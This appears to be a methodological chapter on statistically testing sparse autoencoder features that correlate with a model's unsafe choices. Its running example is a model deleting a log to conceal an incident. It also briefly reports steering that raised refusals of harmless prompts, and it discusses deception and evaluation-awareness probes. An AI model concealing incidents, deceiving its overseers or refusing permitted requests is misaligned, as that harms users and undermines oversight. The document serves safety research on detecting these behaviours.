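### From a ranking to a selection

The simplest rule keeps the k features with the highest scores. *NExT-Guard* typically keeps 32, and Cho and colleagues keep one per layer. This limits the amount of later work, but it returns k features even when none has any real connection to L. A threshold on the score can return an empty list, but the right threshold depends on the number of prompts and features. With 20,000 unrelated features, a cut-off at p < 0.05 would select about 1,000 of them by chance.

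The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure adjusts the cut-off to the number of features. Each feature first needs a p-value, the probability of a score at least as extreme if the feature were unrelated to L. The researcher can estimate it by shuffling the log odds among the prompts many times and counting how often the shuffled score equals or exceeds the real one. With M features, the researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

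$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{M}\,q$$

and selects the first k features. The number q limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of unrelated features among those selected. Take ten features and q = 0.1, with p-values 0.001, 0.024, 0.028 and seven others above 0.2. The cut-offs for the first three are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. The third p-value passes, so the procedure selects all three features, even though the second missed its own cut-off.

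The procedure is also a reason to use a mild activity filter. With 400 prompts, a feature that fires on only one of them cannot get a one-sided p-value below 1/400, because a shuffle puts the highest log odds on that prompt once in 400 times. Among 20,000 features at q = 0.1, it could pass only if at least 500 features passed. For a feature that fires equally strongly on three prompts, the smallest possible p-value is about 1 in 10.6 million, so it could pass alone. Removing features that fire on only one or two prompts therefore loses little, and it lowers M, which loosens the cut-offs for the rest.

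Guo and colleagues apply Benjamini–Hochberg separately within each of eleven tasks, although they argue for selecting by attribution when the aim is to change the output. The procedure controls the false discovery rate if the tests are independent or have a certain kind of positive dependence. Simple shuffling treats prompts as independent, although prompts from the same scenario family are not. A false discovery here is a feature with no association with L, so a feature that correlates with L through prompt length counts as a true discovery.

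### Knockoffs

Benjamini–Hochberg tests each feature separately, so if ten features respond to the word "delete", all ten can pass. Model-X knockoffs instead test whether a feature still helps to predict the outcome when all the other features are known. The method compares each feature with a synthetic copy that has the same statistical relationships to the other features but no additional information about the outcome. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied this method to the small model Pythia-70M, using 4,096 movie-review sentences labelled positive or negative.

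1. Reduce the number of features. The autoencoder had 32,768, and Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation, because estimating how the features vary together requires more samples than features.

2. Make the copies without using the labels. Swapping any set of features with their copies must leave the joint distribution unchanged. For a single feature x with mean 0 and variance 1, the Gaussian recipe is x̃ = (1 − s)x + √(2s − s²)·u, where u is random noise and s, between 0 and 1, controls how far the copy departs from the original. The copy again has variance 1.

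3. Fit one sparse logistic regression to all 1,024 columns, originals and copies together.

4. Subtract the size of each copy's weight from the size of the original's:

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

5. For a threshold t, count the features with W_j at or above t, called N₊(t), and those with W_j at or below −t, called N₋(t). Select every feature that reaches the smallest t for which

$$\frac{1+N_{-}(t)}{N_{+}(t)}\le q$$

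The last step works because an uninformative feature is as likely to rank below its copy as above it. The number of features at or below −t therefore estimates how many uninformative ones are at or above t. If 25 features reach 0.2 and one falls to −0.2 or lower, the ratio is (1 + 1)/25 = 0.08, which is acceptable at q = 0.1. If 40 reach 0.1 and five fall to −0.1 or lower, the ratio is (5 + 1)/40 = 0.15, which is too high. At q = 0.1, the rule selects either no features or at least ten.

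Enkhbayar selected 129 of the 512 features at a threshold of 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 features had values of −0.158 or lower. Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the examined features carry information about sentiment and 75% do not. The result doesn't show that the 75% carry none, because a feature can miss the threshold when it is redundant or its signal is weak. Enkhbayar also cites the selected features' average W, which is 5.4 times the average size of W among the others. Selecting the features with the highest W guarantees such a gap, so the ratio is not separate evidence.

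The more serious problem is that the copies don't resemble real activations. According to the abstract, the guarantee relies on a Gaussian approximation of the true distribution of activations, which contradicts the introduction's claim that no assumption of normality is needed. Real activations are never negative and are mostly zero (the feature with the third-highest W fired on only 5.2% of sentences), whereas a Gaussian copy is often negative and almost never exactly zero. Swapping a feature with its copy would be easy to detect, so the condition in step 2 fails, and the actual false discovery rate could be above or below 10%. Shuffling the labels and counting how many features still pass would be a useful check. The only accuracy figure, 77.4%, comes from the data used for fitting.

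In the log example, the regression could include fewer than 400 features because there are 400 prompts, so most of the selection would happen at the activity filter. The regression would also have to predict L instead of a label. For a search this small, Benjamini–Hochberg followed by a held-out test is probably better.

### CorrSteer, a working pipeline

Cho and colleagues built CorrSteer to improve a model's answers. It ranks features by their correlation with the success of the model's answers and keeps only those with positive correlations. One version uses the single best feature overall, and another uses the best feature in each layer. A third tests the per-layer features on validation data and drops those that don't improve the results.

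The pipeline then steers the model by adding each selected feature's decoder direction to the residual stream from the last prompt token onward. It scales each direction by c_i, the feature's mean activation over the successful answers. The whole process took about nine minutes for 4,000 samples on one consumer graphics card. The table gives the results for Gemma-2 2B, with the standard deviation across runs where it exceeds two points. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

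| Task | Unsteered, % | Best feature per layer, % | After pruning, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 52.2 | 55.5 | 54.7 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | 59.5 | 62.1 | 66.0 ± 2.2 |
| HarmBench (refusals) | 46.6 ± 2.8 | 73.8 ± 8.8 | 66.1 ± 20.2 |
| GSM8K | 54.4 | 40.3 ± 24.4 | 53.1 |

The gain of 27 points on HarmBench is the largest, but it comes from only 108 samples, and the researchers recommend about 4,000 for stable selection. In a separate run at the default strength, refusals of harmful requests rose from 46.4% to 60.4%, but refusals of harmless prompts in the XSTest benchmark also rose, from 2.4% to 21.9%. One would expect this from the discovery data, because every HarmBench prompt is harmful, so a feature for refusing harmful requests and a feature for refusing anything have the same correlation with success. In the log example, including prompts on which deleting a file is harmless would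 guard against the same problem.

Much of the gain on MMLU may also come from better formatting rather than knowledge. In one run, steering raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.3%. Restricting the unsteered model's answers to the letters A to D gave 55.4%, so better formatting could account for about three quarters of the improvement. Cho and colleagues disagree, because steering without the features whose descriptions mention punctuation, code or other formatting kept 89% of the average gain. But a feature described as medical or mathematical can still make the model more likely to answer with a letter, and restricting the answers is a more direct comparison.

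The control experiments are less informative than they look. The steered model scored 6.2% on MMLU with shuffled success labels and 6.3% with randomly chosen features. Both scores are far below the 25% expected from guessing, so the steering evidently disrupted the answers. We can still conclude from the controls that not every set of features would have helped.

The share of features kept after pruning roughly shows how often a top correlation leads to a useful feature. For Llama-3.1 8B, Cho and colleagues kept 27 of 31 features on HarmBench, 24 on MMLU, and 5 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

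## Testing the selected features on held-out data

When thousands of features are ranked by their correlation with the log odds, some rank high partly by chance. A feature's correlation on the discovery data is its true correlation (the value an unlimited supply of similar prompts would give) plus a chance error, and the top-ranked features tend to be those whose errors raised their correlations. Held-out prompts produce new errors, which are as likely to lower a correlation as to raise it.

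### Why the best of many correlations is too high

Suppose an autoencoder has 16,384 features that vary independently of each other and have no connection to the log odds. With 100 discovery prompts, each correlation scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.10. To find out how often a single feature reaches |r| = 0.40, the researcher converts r into a t statistic:

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}} = 0.40\sqrt{\frac{98}{0.84}} = 4.32$$

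By chance, about one feature in 27,000 has a t at least this far from zero. Among 16,384 features, the expected number is 0.61, and the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.61) = 0.46. The largest |r| averages about 0.40 and lies between 0.37 and 0.45 in nine searches out of ten. Since the feature with the largest |r| has no connection to the log odds, its expected correlation on held-out prompts is zero.

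The calculation assumes roughly normal log odds, but the feature activations can have any distribution, including one that is mostly zeros. Real features overlap, so 16,384 of them behave like a smaller number of independent ones. Even a tenth as many independent features (1,638) would produce a largest |r| of about 0.35. The number of prompts matters much more. With 400 prompts and all 16,384 features, the largest |r| would average about 0.21.

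Real correlations also shrink on held-out data. If a feature's true correlation is 0.30 and the researcher keeps only features that reach 0.40 on 100 discovery prompts, sampling error will raise this feature's measured correlation enough to pass about 13% of the time. When it passes, its discovery correlation averages 0.44. Its correlation on held-out prompts averages 0.30, and this drop doesn't mean that the feature failed.

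A simple formula estimates how much shrinkage to expect. If the true correlations of all the features are roughly normal around zero with standard deviation τ, a feature with discovery correlation r has an expected held-out correlation of about

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + 1/n}\; r$$

With τ = 0.05 and 100 discovery prompts, the fraction is 0.0025/0.0125 = 0.2, so a discovery correlation of 0.40 predicts a held-out correlation of 0.08. With 400 prompts, the fraction is 0.5 and the predicted correlation is 0.20. The formula is only a rough guide because the researcher doesn't know τ beforehand, and because the correlations of a few strong features among thousands of irrelevant ones would not follow a normal distribution.

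### Data splitting and the dispute over circular analysis

The usual remedy is to choose a hypothesis using one part of the data and test it on another. An ordinary significance test is valid on the second part, however many hypotheses the researcher tried on the first, because the second part played no role in the choice. Guo and colleagues cite an early treatment of this method, the statistician David Cox's *A note on data-splitting for the evaluation of significance levels* (1975).

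The same problem caused a dispute in neuroscience in 2009. Functional MRI measures brain activity in many thousands of small cubes called voxels, and researchers were correlating each voxel with a personality or emotion score. In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) objected that many researchers had selected voxels for their high correlations and then reported those voxels' correlations as their result. *The Failure of Blobology*, a polemical look back at brain imaging, recalls that Vul and others had noticed high correlations even between brain activity and how fast people left the scanner room. It adds that statisticians already knew the problem well, and that having thousands of voxels to choose from made it worse. A sparse autoencoder gives researchers a similar number of features to choose from.

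Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) named the wider problem in *Circular Analysis in Systems Neuroscience*. Circular analysis, or double dipping, means using the same data to select what to analyse and then to draw conclusions about it. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives an example that doesn't involve correlations. Researchers find no overall change in a group of neurons after a manipulation, so they split the neurons by their activity beforehand. The neurons that started with low activity now seem to have become more active. Noise alone would produce this result, because a neuron that was unusually quiet in the first measurement will probably be less quiet in the second.

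Researchers can double dip without bad intentions. According to *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings*, they often alternate between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" tests for months, until they no longer know which came first. Someone searching for features can easily do the same by trying layer 18, then layer 20, then maximum pooling, and looking at the correlations each time. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) concludes that when selected sparse autoencoder features clear the selection threshold, this reflects how the pipeline works and is not a finding.

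### The test step by step

1. Freeze the analysis. Besides the selected features, their signs and the threshold, the researcher writes down the layer, the token position and the pooling rule.

2. Run the model on the held-out prompts, and record the log odds and the activations of the selected features with exactly these settings.

3. Compute each feature's held-out r, and count any feature that is silent on every held-out prompt as not retained.

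4. Report how many signs agree, the average size of the held-out correlations across all selected features, an interval for each one, and the share retained.

5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with randomly chosen features that are about as active as the selected ones.

Held-out data can influence an analysis in small ways. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* chooses its probe's penalty and its alarm threshold on separate validation data, so test outcomes don't affect these settings or the choice of features. Guo and colleagues used 7,063 prompts for selection and 1,755 for evaluation, but they also used the evaluation prompts to set the step sizes of one steering experiment. They therefore call those comparisons descriptive, and they separately label the analyses they specified only after seeing aggregate results. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* lists the changes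 its researchers made after freezing their specification, which lets readers judge how much those changes matter. One change was the three-way split of 1,200 text sequences, with 60% for training the autoencoder, 20% for scoring features and 20% for the final test.

Selected features that never activate on the held-out data are common enough that a test needs a rule for counting them. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) selected 71 features on 18 contexts and evaluated them on 18 separate clusters of contexts, where only 57 were active. Leaving the 14 silent features out of the denominator would inflate any success rate by about a quarter. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) warns of a similar problem with correlations between features, since many of its features never fired on a reference set of 99 prompts.

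This is an invented example of a report on five features tested with 100 held-out prompts. Under a rule fixed in advance, each correlation must keep its sign and have an absolute value of at least 0.20.

| Feature | Discovery r | Held-out r | 95% interval | Retained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.12 to 0.48 | yes |
| Q | −0.43 | −0.22 | −0.40 to −0.02 | yes |
| R | 0.41 | −0.05 | −0.24 to 0.15 | no |
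| S | 0.39 | −0.24 | −0.42 to −0.05 | no, the sign changed |
| T | 0.38 | undefined | none | no, silent on all prompts |

The researcher can compute the intervals with Fisher's transformation, which turns r into a number with a nearly constant standard error:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(z) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For feature P, z is 0.32 and the standard error is 0.10, so the interval for z runs from 0.12 to 0.52. Reversing the transformation gives an interval of 0.12 to 0.48 for the correlation. The interval for feature R includes both zero and 0.15, so the test hasn't shown that R is unrelated to the log odds.

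The average should cover all selected features, because the retained ones have been selected a second time, which biases their held-out correlations upward. If a feature's true correlation is 0.15 and the threshold is 0.20, it passes about 31% of the time, and when it passes, its held-out correlation averages 0.26. In the example, the discovery correlations average 0.41 in absolute value. The held-out average is 0.05, counting each correlation as positive if it keeps its discovery sign and negative if it flips, and counting the silent feature as zero. Averaging only the retained features, P and Q, would give 0.27. To estimate the size of the retained correlations without this bias, the researcher needs a third set of prompts.

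The comparison with random features in the last step can change the conclusion. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) tested an adapted version of HalluSAE, which uses sparse autoencoder features to predict a model's errors, on multiple-choice questions. Its average AUROC on test data was 0.775. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct answer, so guessing would score 0.5. The same method with randomly chosen features scored 0.761, so selecting the features added very little predictive power.

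### How many noise features pass

With 100 independent held-out prompts, a correlation is significant at the 5% level when |r| is about 0.20 or more. If the researcher tests 50 noise features, 2.5 of them will pass on average. Requiring each correlation to have the same sign as in the discovery data halves this to 1.25, because a noise feature's held-out correlation is equally likely to be positive or negative.

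The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the features, leaving 0.1% for each. This raises the threshold to about 0.32 and keeps the probability that any noise feature passes at 5% or less. The stricter threshold also removes many features that do correlate with the choices. A feature with a true correlation of 0.30 passes the 0.20 threshold 86% of the time but the Bonferroni threshold only 40% of the time. The 0.20 threshold is reasonable if every retained feature goes into an experiment that would expose the false ones, but Bonferroni is safer if the paper will name a single feature as a correlate of unsafe choices. Controlling the false discovery rate is a compromise between the two.

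The signs of the correlations contain some information even when no single correlation passes the test. If 50 features were independent noise, 25 would keep their signs on the held-out data on average, and 32 or more would do so only about 3% of the time. But real features often come in near duplicates that keep or change their signs together. Ten copies of one feature that kept its sign by chance would add ten agreements, so for most autoencoders the chance of seeing 32 or more is higher than 3%.

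Fixing the sign in advance can also prevent a failure from being counted as a success. *HiPACE* (2026) studies feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over cases that a more general feature should cover. Its researchers had committed to accepting a proxy measure only if a certain Spearman correlation was −0.6 or lower. The correlation was +0.41 across 50 families of related words, and an external replication also failed. With 50 data points, any correlation beyond about 0.28 in either direction is significant at the 5% level, so a test that ignored the sign would have counted +0.41 as a success.

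### Resampling by scenario family

All of these thresholds assume that each prompt is an independent observation. But a researcher might write 20 situations and produce five versions of each, with different file names or mishaps. The five versions form a scenario family and will have similar log odds and feature activations, so the 100 prompts contain less information than 100 unrelated ones would.

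Suppose every family has m prompts, and let κ_f and κ_L be the correlations between two prompts of the same family in the feature's activation and in the log odds. For a noise feature, the variance of r is then roughly

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) \approx \frac{1 + (m-1)\,\kappa_f\,\kappa_L}{n}$$

With m = 5, κ_f = 0.8 and κ_L = 0.6, the numerator is 1 + 4 × 0.48 = 2.92. The 100 prompts are then equivalent to about 34 independent ones, and the 5% threshold rises from 0.20 to about 0.34. Keeping the 0.20 threshold would pass about a quarter of the noise features, or 12 to 13 of 50, instead of the 2.5 expected from the simple calculation.

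Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, checked one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and found it in 12% of the papers. He suspected it in another 36%, but those papers didn't give enough detail to be sure.

The bootstrap handles the problem by resampling whole families. With 20 held-out families, the researcher draws 20 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps all the prompts of every family drawn. The researcher then computes r for each selected feature and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of a feature's r values form its interval. Prompts from the same family are always included or left out together, so the interval reflects how much r would vary if the researcher had written different situations.

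Okcu and colleagues' data are an extreme case of nesting. Their 98,310 readings of a model's preferred move come from only 95 runs through the grid, and they compute their intervals by resampling whole runs. If the readings within each run were identical, treating them all as independent would make the intervals about 32 times too narrow (the square root of 98,310/95). The real factor is smaller because preferences change within a run, but finding it requires resampling.

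The bootstrap can't make up for a small number of families. If a feature fires in only one of the 20 families, that family is missing from about 36% of the resamples, and r is undefined in all of them. The interval then describes only the resamples that include that family. Even for features without this problem, intervals from only a few families tend to be too narrow. With a fixed budget, it is usually better to write 50 situations with two versions each than ten situations with ten versions each.

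### Shuffling the log odds

Shuffling the log odds among the prompts, as for the p-values of the discovery scores, is known as a permutation test. It replaces theoretical thresholds with simulated ones. After B shuffles, of which b give a result at least as extreme as the real one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+B}$$

The smallest possible p-value with 999 shuffles is 0.001, just enough for the Bonferroni correction with 50 features.

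When the test uses the discovery data, the p-value depends heavily on what the researcher recomputes after each shuffle. Suppose the best of the 16,384 noise features has r = 0.40. Shuffling the log odds and recomputing r for this feature alone would give a p-value of about 1 in 27,000, because very few shuffles would give this particular feature such a strong correlation. If the researcher repeats the whole search after each shuffle, including the activity filter, the ranking and any choice among layers, the best feature is at least as strong in about 46% of shuffles. The second p-value is the right one because it compares the best feature in the original data with the best feature from each shuffle.

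The shuffle test is simpler on held-out data because the features have already been selected. The researcher only has to shuffle the held-out log odds and count how many of the 50 features pass with the expected sign. The activations stay unchanged, so near-duplicate features still pass or fail together. If 12 features pass in the real data and 12 or more pass in only 1% of the shuffles, chance is an unlikely explanation for the group's result, although the test doesn't show which of the 12 correlations are real.

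Scenario families complicate the shuffling, because moving log odds freely between prompts destroys the similarity within families. One solution is to shuffle only within each family. This tests whether the feature correlates with the log odds among versions of the same situation, and ignores differences between situations. Another is to move each family's log odds as a block to another family of the same size, so that the comparison includes those differences. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) restricts its shuffle in the first way, but within language models instead of scenario families. It compares selected with random features in three models and shuffles only within each one, so that differences between the models aren't mistaken for an effect of selection.

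*Look Before You Steer* shuffles later, after selecting up to 300 features per condition. It tests whether geometric properties of these features predict how well they steer the model. To compare the result with chance, it reassigns the geometric measurements among the features 1,000 times and repeats the correlation analysis. This is sensible for a question about features already selected, but it would not be enough to show that the features themselves correlate with unsafe choices.

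### What splitting costs

Held-out prompts can't be used to find features. Suppose a researcher has 200 independent prompts and 16,384 features, one of which has a true correlation of 0.35. Without a split, the researcher can score every feature on all 200 prompts and apply a Bonferroni correction for 16,384 tests. The correlation threshold is about 0.32, and the feature has a 66% chance of passing.

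If the researcher splits the prompts evenly, the feature has to pass two tests. On the discovery half, it needs a correlation of about 0.29 to get into the top 50, and it has a 73% chance of reaching that. On the held-out half, it needs about 0.32 to pass the Bonferroni threshold for 50 features, and it has a 61% chance of reaching that. Its chance of passing both tests is 45%, so splitting reduces its chance of success by about a third. The reduction is negligible for a feature with a true correlation of 0.50, which would still pass both tests about 97% of the time.

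In return, the held-out correlation is an almost unbiased estimate of the true correlation, whereas the correlation from all 200 prompts is inflated whenever it passes the test. The unsplit test also needs p-values that are accurate near 3 in a million, where small departures from normal log odds can matter a lot. It doesn't correct for anything the researcher tried informally, such as other layers or pooling rules. A researcher who has already experimented with the discovery data will almost always need to test on fresh prompts.

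Enkhbayar lists validation on other datasets among the existing practices that lack statistical guarantees, and calls it "expensive and often infeasible". That objection is fair when every label requires human work, but log odds come from the model itself, and each extra prompt needs only one or two passes. Most of the work is in writing enough situations that differ from each other.

Researchers can recover some of the statistical power lost by splitting the data if they repeat the process with the halves swapped, selecting features on the second half and testing them on the first. The two selections will differ, so the combined result describes the selection procedure more than any fixed list of features. The two results are also not independent, because every prompt is used in both.

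There is no standard ratio of selection data to held-out data. *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* split its questions in half, while Guo and colleagues used 80% of their prompts for selection. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) also used an 80:20 split, with 1,400 pairs of answers for selection and 350 held-out prompts for each model, spread evenly over seven domains. The number of held-out prompts matters more than the ratio. With 350 independent prompts, the Bonferroni threshold for 50 features is a correlation of about 0.18, and a feature with a true correlation of 0.20 passes 68% of the time. With 100 prompts, it passes only 9% of the time.

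### Studies that come close

As of early October 2026, no published study appears to select sparse autoencoder features by their correlation with unsafe-minus-safe log odds and then report those features' correlations on held-out prompts. Several studies use parts of this design.

| Study | Outcome | How it chooses features | What it tests on separate data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | success of the model's answers, including refusals | correlation | whether steering with each feature improves the results |
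| Guo and colleagues | log probability of the correct answer | correlation and several other scores | effects of changing the features |
| *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (HalluSAE comparison) | errors on multiple-choice questions | weights of a classifier | how well the classifier predicts errors |
| Jaipersaud and Creager | log odds of a harmful choice | no features | prediction from the goal's importance and the harm's severity |
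| Chen and colleagues | preference among tool calls | no features, but probes | preferences and safety judgments in 60 scenarios |

*When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) comes closest in the behaviour it studies, because it compares prompts that a model refused with harmful prompts that it complied with. On each of three splits of the data, the researchers ranked features by how differently they fired in the two groups and listed the top 800. Across the three lists, 671 features appeared in all three, 131 in exactly two and 125 in only one. On average, two lists shared about 89% of their features.

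Noise would not produce such stable lists from separate prompts, so luck can't explain most of this ranking. But if the splits reuse many of the same prompts, the lists also share errors, which makes the overlap higher than it would be with separate prompts. Overlap also doesn't measure the size of an association. The difference between the groups fell rapidly with rank, so a feature near the bottom of the top 800 could be stable and still nearly useless for predicting a refusal.

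The missing study looks feasible with public tools, since *Gemma Scope 2* covers Gemma3-27B, one of the models whose tool-call preferences Chen and colleagues measured. But their 60 held-out scenarios would be too few for a strict test. A correlation would have to reach about 0.25 to be significant at the 5% level, or about 0.41 with a Bonferroni correction for 50 features. Only a feature whose true correlation is strong is likely to reach 0.41.

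## How held-out data can share a confound with discovery data

Testing on held-out prompts exposes features that ranked high by luck, because a chance correlation rarely repeats in a second sample. It doesn't expose a confound that both samples share. If a researcher writes 400 prompts and randomly assigns half of them to the discovery data, any property of the prompts that affects both a feature's activation and the log odds will do so in both halves.

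### Two families and a correlation of 0.74

Suppose the prompts come from two scenario families of equal size. In the first, a script has misprinted some invoices, and the model leans towards reporting the error, with mean log odds of −2 for deleting the log instead. In the second, a script has wiped customer records, and the model leans towards deleting the log, with mean log odds of +2. One feature responds to words about databases, and its mean activation is 3 higher in the second family than in the first. Within each family, the activation and the log odds each have a standard deviation of 1 and are uncorrelated.

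Across both families, the mean is 1.5 for the feature and 0 for the log odds. Each family therefore lies 1.5 away from the overall mean in activation and 2 away in log odds. These distances add to the variances and produce all of the covariance:

$$r = \frac{1.5 \times 2}{\sqrt{(1 + 1.5^2)(1 + 2^2)}} = \frac{3}{\sqrt{3.25 \times 5}} \approx 0.74$$

A random split puts both families in both halves, so the held-out correlation will also be about 0.74. Even if an uneven split drew 90% of the held-out prompts from one family, the correlation would still be about 0.51. The pooled correlation can also have the opposite sign to the correlation within each family. If the correlation within each family were −0.5, the pooled correlation would be +0.62.

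The correlation of 0.74 correctly describes these two families, and it would predict the log odds of further prompts from them. But it gives no reason to expect the feature to distinguish, within a fixed situation, the prompts on which the model deletes the log from those on which it doesn't. Resampling whole families would at least give a warning, because half of the resamples would contain only one family and show a correlation near zero.

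### Where confounds come from

Scenario identity is the confound in this example, and sparse autoencoder features contain a lot of information about it. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) pooled about 105,000 malicious and benign prompts from 18 public datasets. A classifier using only sparse autoencoder features identified each prompt's source dataset with 96.6% accuracy. Several of the datasets contain only malicious or only benign prompts, so a feature that identifies one of them also predicts whether a prompt is labelled malicious.

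Trigger words are a second source of shared confounds. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate malicious from benign requests, then tested them on harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these questions. On the original data, the probes were more than 98% accurate, but a naive Bayes classifier that only counted words and short phrases reached 84% to 100%. The same baseline is worth computing for log odds, because if word counts predict them as well as a selected feature does, the feature may be responding to the words.

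Sparse autoencoders may be especially prone to this problem. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue that a sparsity penalty favours simple cues over complex patterns that occur with them. Suppose an activation vector has a component of length 1 along the direction of a cue word and another of length 1 spread evenly over 100 other directions, at 0.1 each. If the decoder has one feature per direction and the penalty is 0.2 times the sum of the activations, the best encoding subtracts 0.1 from every coordinate. This leaves the cue at 0.9 and the other 100 coordinates at zero.

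The researchers acknowledge that this is a simplified model of an autoencoder, but their experimental results are consistent with it. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 features that best separated reasoning from other text. For each feature, they then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate it into text without reasoning. This activated 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination.

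Length can be a confound even when the researcher averages activations over the text. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used such averages to compare replies that people rejected with replies they chose. The rejected replies averaged 49.2 tokens and the chosen ones 37.8. Some of the features whose averages differed most correlated much more strongly with the difference in length than did the features that seemed relevant to reply quality.

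When a researcher produces unsafe choices by adding an instruction, the experimental condition becomes a confound. If half of the prompts in the log example told the model to keep incidents quiet, a feature for that instruction would correlate with the log odds even if it had no connection to the decision. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found this pattern in deception probes, which detected that a model was operating under deceptive instructions but not whether it had carried out the deception.

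Answer format can have an equally large effect. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examined probes meant to detect whether a prompt comes from a test or ordinary use. When the researchers rewrote ordinary prompts in benchmark format, a probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. The error fell to 7.2% when they trained a new probe on data in which format and context varied independently. A study that mixes forced-choice questions with tool calls has the same weakness, because the format changes both the features and the log odds. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* tested 27 autoencoders, and in all of them irrelevant context or a format wrapper changed the features more than small edits to punctuation or wording did.

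### Near-duplicates and leakage

Leakage occurs when information about specific held-out prompts gets into the discovery data, usually through near-duplicates. It can even let chance correlations pass a held-out test. Suppose each of 100 held-out prompts is a reworded copy of a discovery prompt, and the copies correlate with the originals at 0.8 in the feature's activation and 0.6 in the log odds. A noise feature that correlated with the log odds at 0.40 on the discovery prompts would have an expected held-out correlation of 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.19, and it would pass a threshold of 0.20 nearly half the time.

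*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes an extreme case in which probes scored close to a perfect AUROC of 1.0 even in a control designed to contain nothing to detect. The dataset included bit-identical activation vectors, and ordinary cross-validation had put some copies in the training data and others in the test data. Keeping each cluster of duplicates on one side of the split removed the problem.

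Leakage can also make a result look worse. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used pairs of nearly identical texts with opposite labels. When a random split separated the pairs, each test text closely resembled a training text with the opposite label, and accuracy was 24.4%, well below chance. Keeping both texts of a pair on the same side of the split raised accuracy to 56%. A researcher who writes a permitted and a forbidden version of each scenario would create similar pairs.

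How much grouping changes a result depends on the method and the data. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tested probes on questions about scientists. With a small neural network as the probe and activations from a Llama model, AUROC was 0.904 when questions about the same person could fall on both sides of the split, and 0.765 when they couldn't. A second method's AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 across the comparisons. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), where probes detect errors, grouping all variants of a problem changed AUROC by at most 0.003 in each of five models. Grouping barely changes the result when there is no leakage, so there is rarely a reason to skip it. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) keeps all answers to a question on the same side of the split and checks this in code, after its author found that leakage had inflated the results of an earlier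 paper.

### Correlations within families

Grouping near-duplicates would leave the 0.74 in the two-family example untouched, because the confound there is the family itself. A within-family correlation removes it by subtracting each family's own means:

$$r_w = \frac{\sum (f - \bar f_g)(L - \bar L_g)}{\sqrt{\sum (f - \bar f_g)^2 \, \sum (L - \bar L_g)^2}}$$

Here f is the feature's activation on a prompt, L is the log odds, and a bar with subscript g marks the average over the prompt's family. In the example, r_w is zero. Subtracting the family averages removes the influence of anything constant within a family, such as its topic or template, but not that of prompt length if length varies within families.

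Using r_w can also remove the effect the researcher is looking for. Perhaps the model deletes the log in the second family because lost customer records are serious, and the feature represents seriousness. The difference between the families would then be real evidence, but r_w excludes it. A researcher with many families can also report the correlation between the family averages. With 20 families, this correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant at the 5% level. With only two families, it is always 1 or −1 and carries no information.

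For r_w to be useful, the versions within a family must differ in something that affects the choice. Renaming the script will probably leave the log odds almost constant, but changing whether a backup of the log exists may shift them considerably.

### Holding out whole families

A stricter test is to select features on some families and test them on others. If the discovery data includes both the invoice and customer-record families, the database feature will rank high. But it may not activate in held-out families about expired certificates or misdirected emails, in which case it fails the test. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies this design to probes by holding out each of eight scenario types in turn. It also trains and tests separately on the Chinese and English versions, so no probe is trained on a translation of a test scenario.

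Even when whole families are held out, they can share a confound with the discovery families. *KinyaMed* (2026) reports that in the first version of its text corpus, no family or exact text appeared in both the training and evaluation data. Yet all 114,321 evaluation rows reused a phrase from the training data, and the phrase determined the label. The corpus's records had listed this overlap from the start, but nobody had read that field. In the log example, a sentence such as "the system log holds the only trace" could be the same kind of confound if the researcher added it to the riskier scenarios in every family.

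Chen and colleagues trained linear probes on judgment prompts and then applied them to action prompts. They wrote 120 scenarios in 12 families, trained the probes on nine families (90 scenarios) and tested them on the other three (30 scenarios). They also removed phrases that gave away the answer, including the words ALLOW and BLOCK. The judgment and action prompts used different templates, and the names, tool aliases, phrasing and answer symbols varied between the splits.

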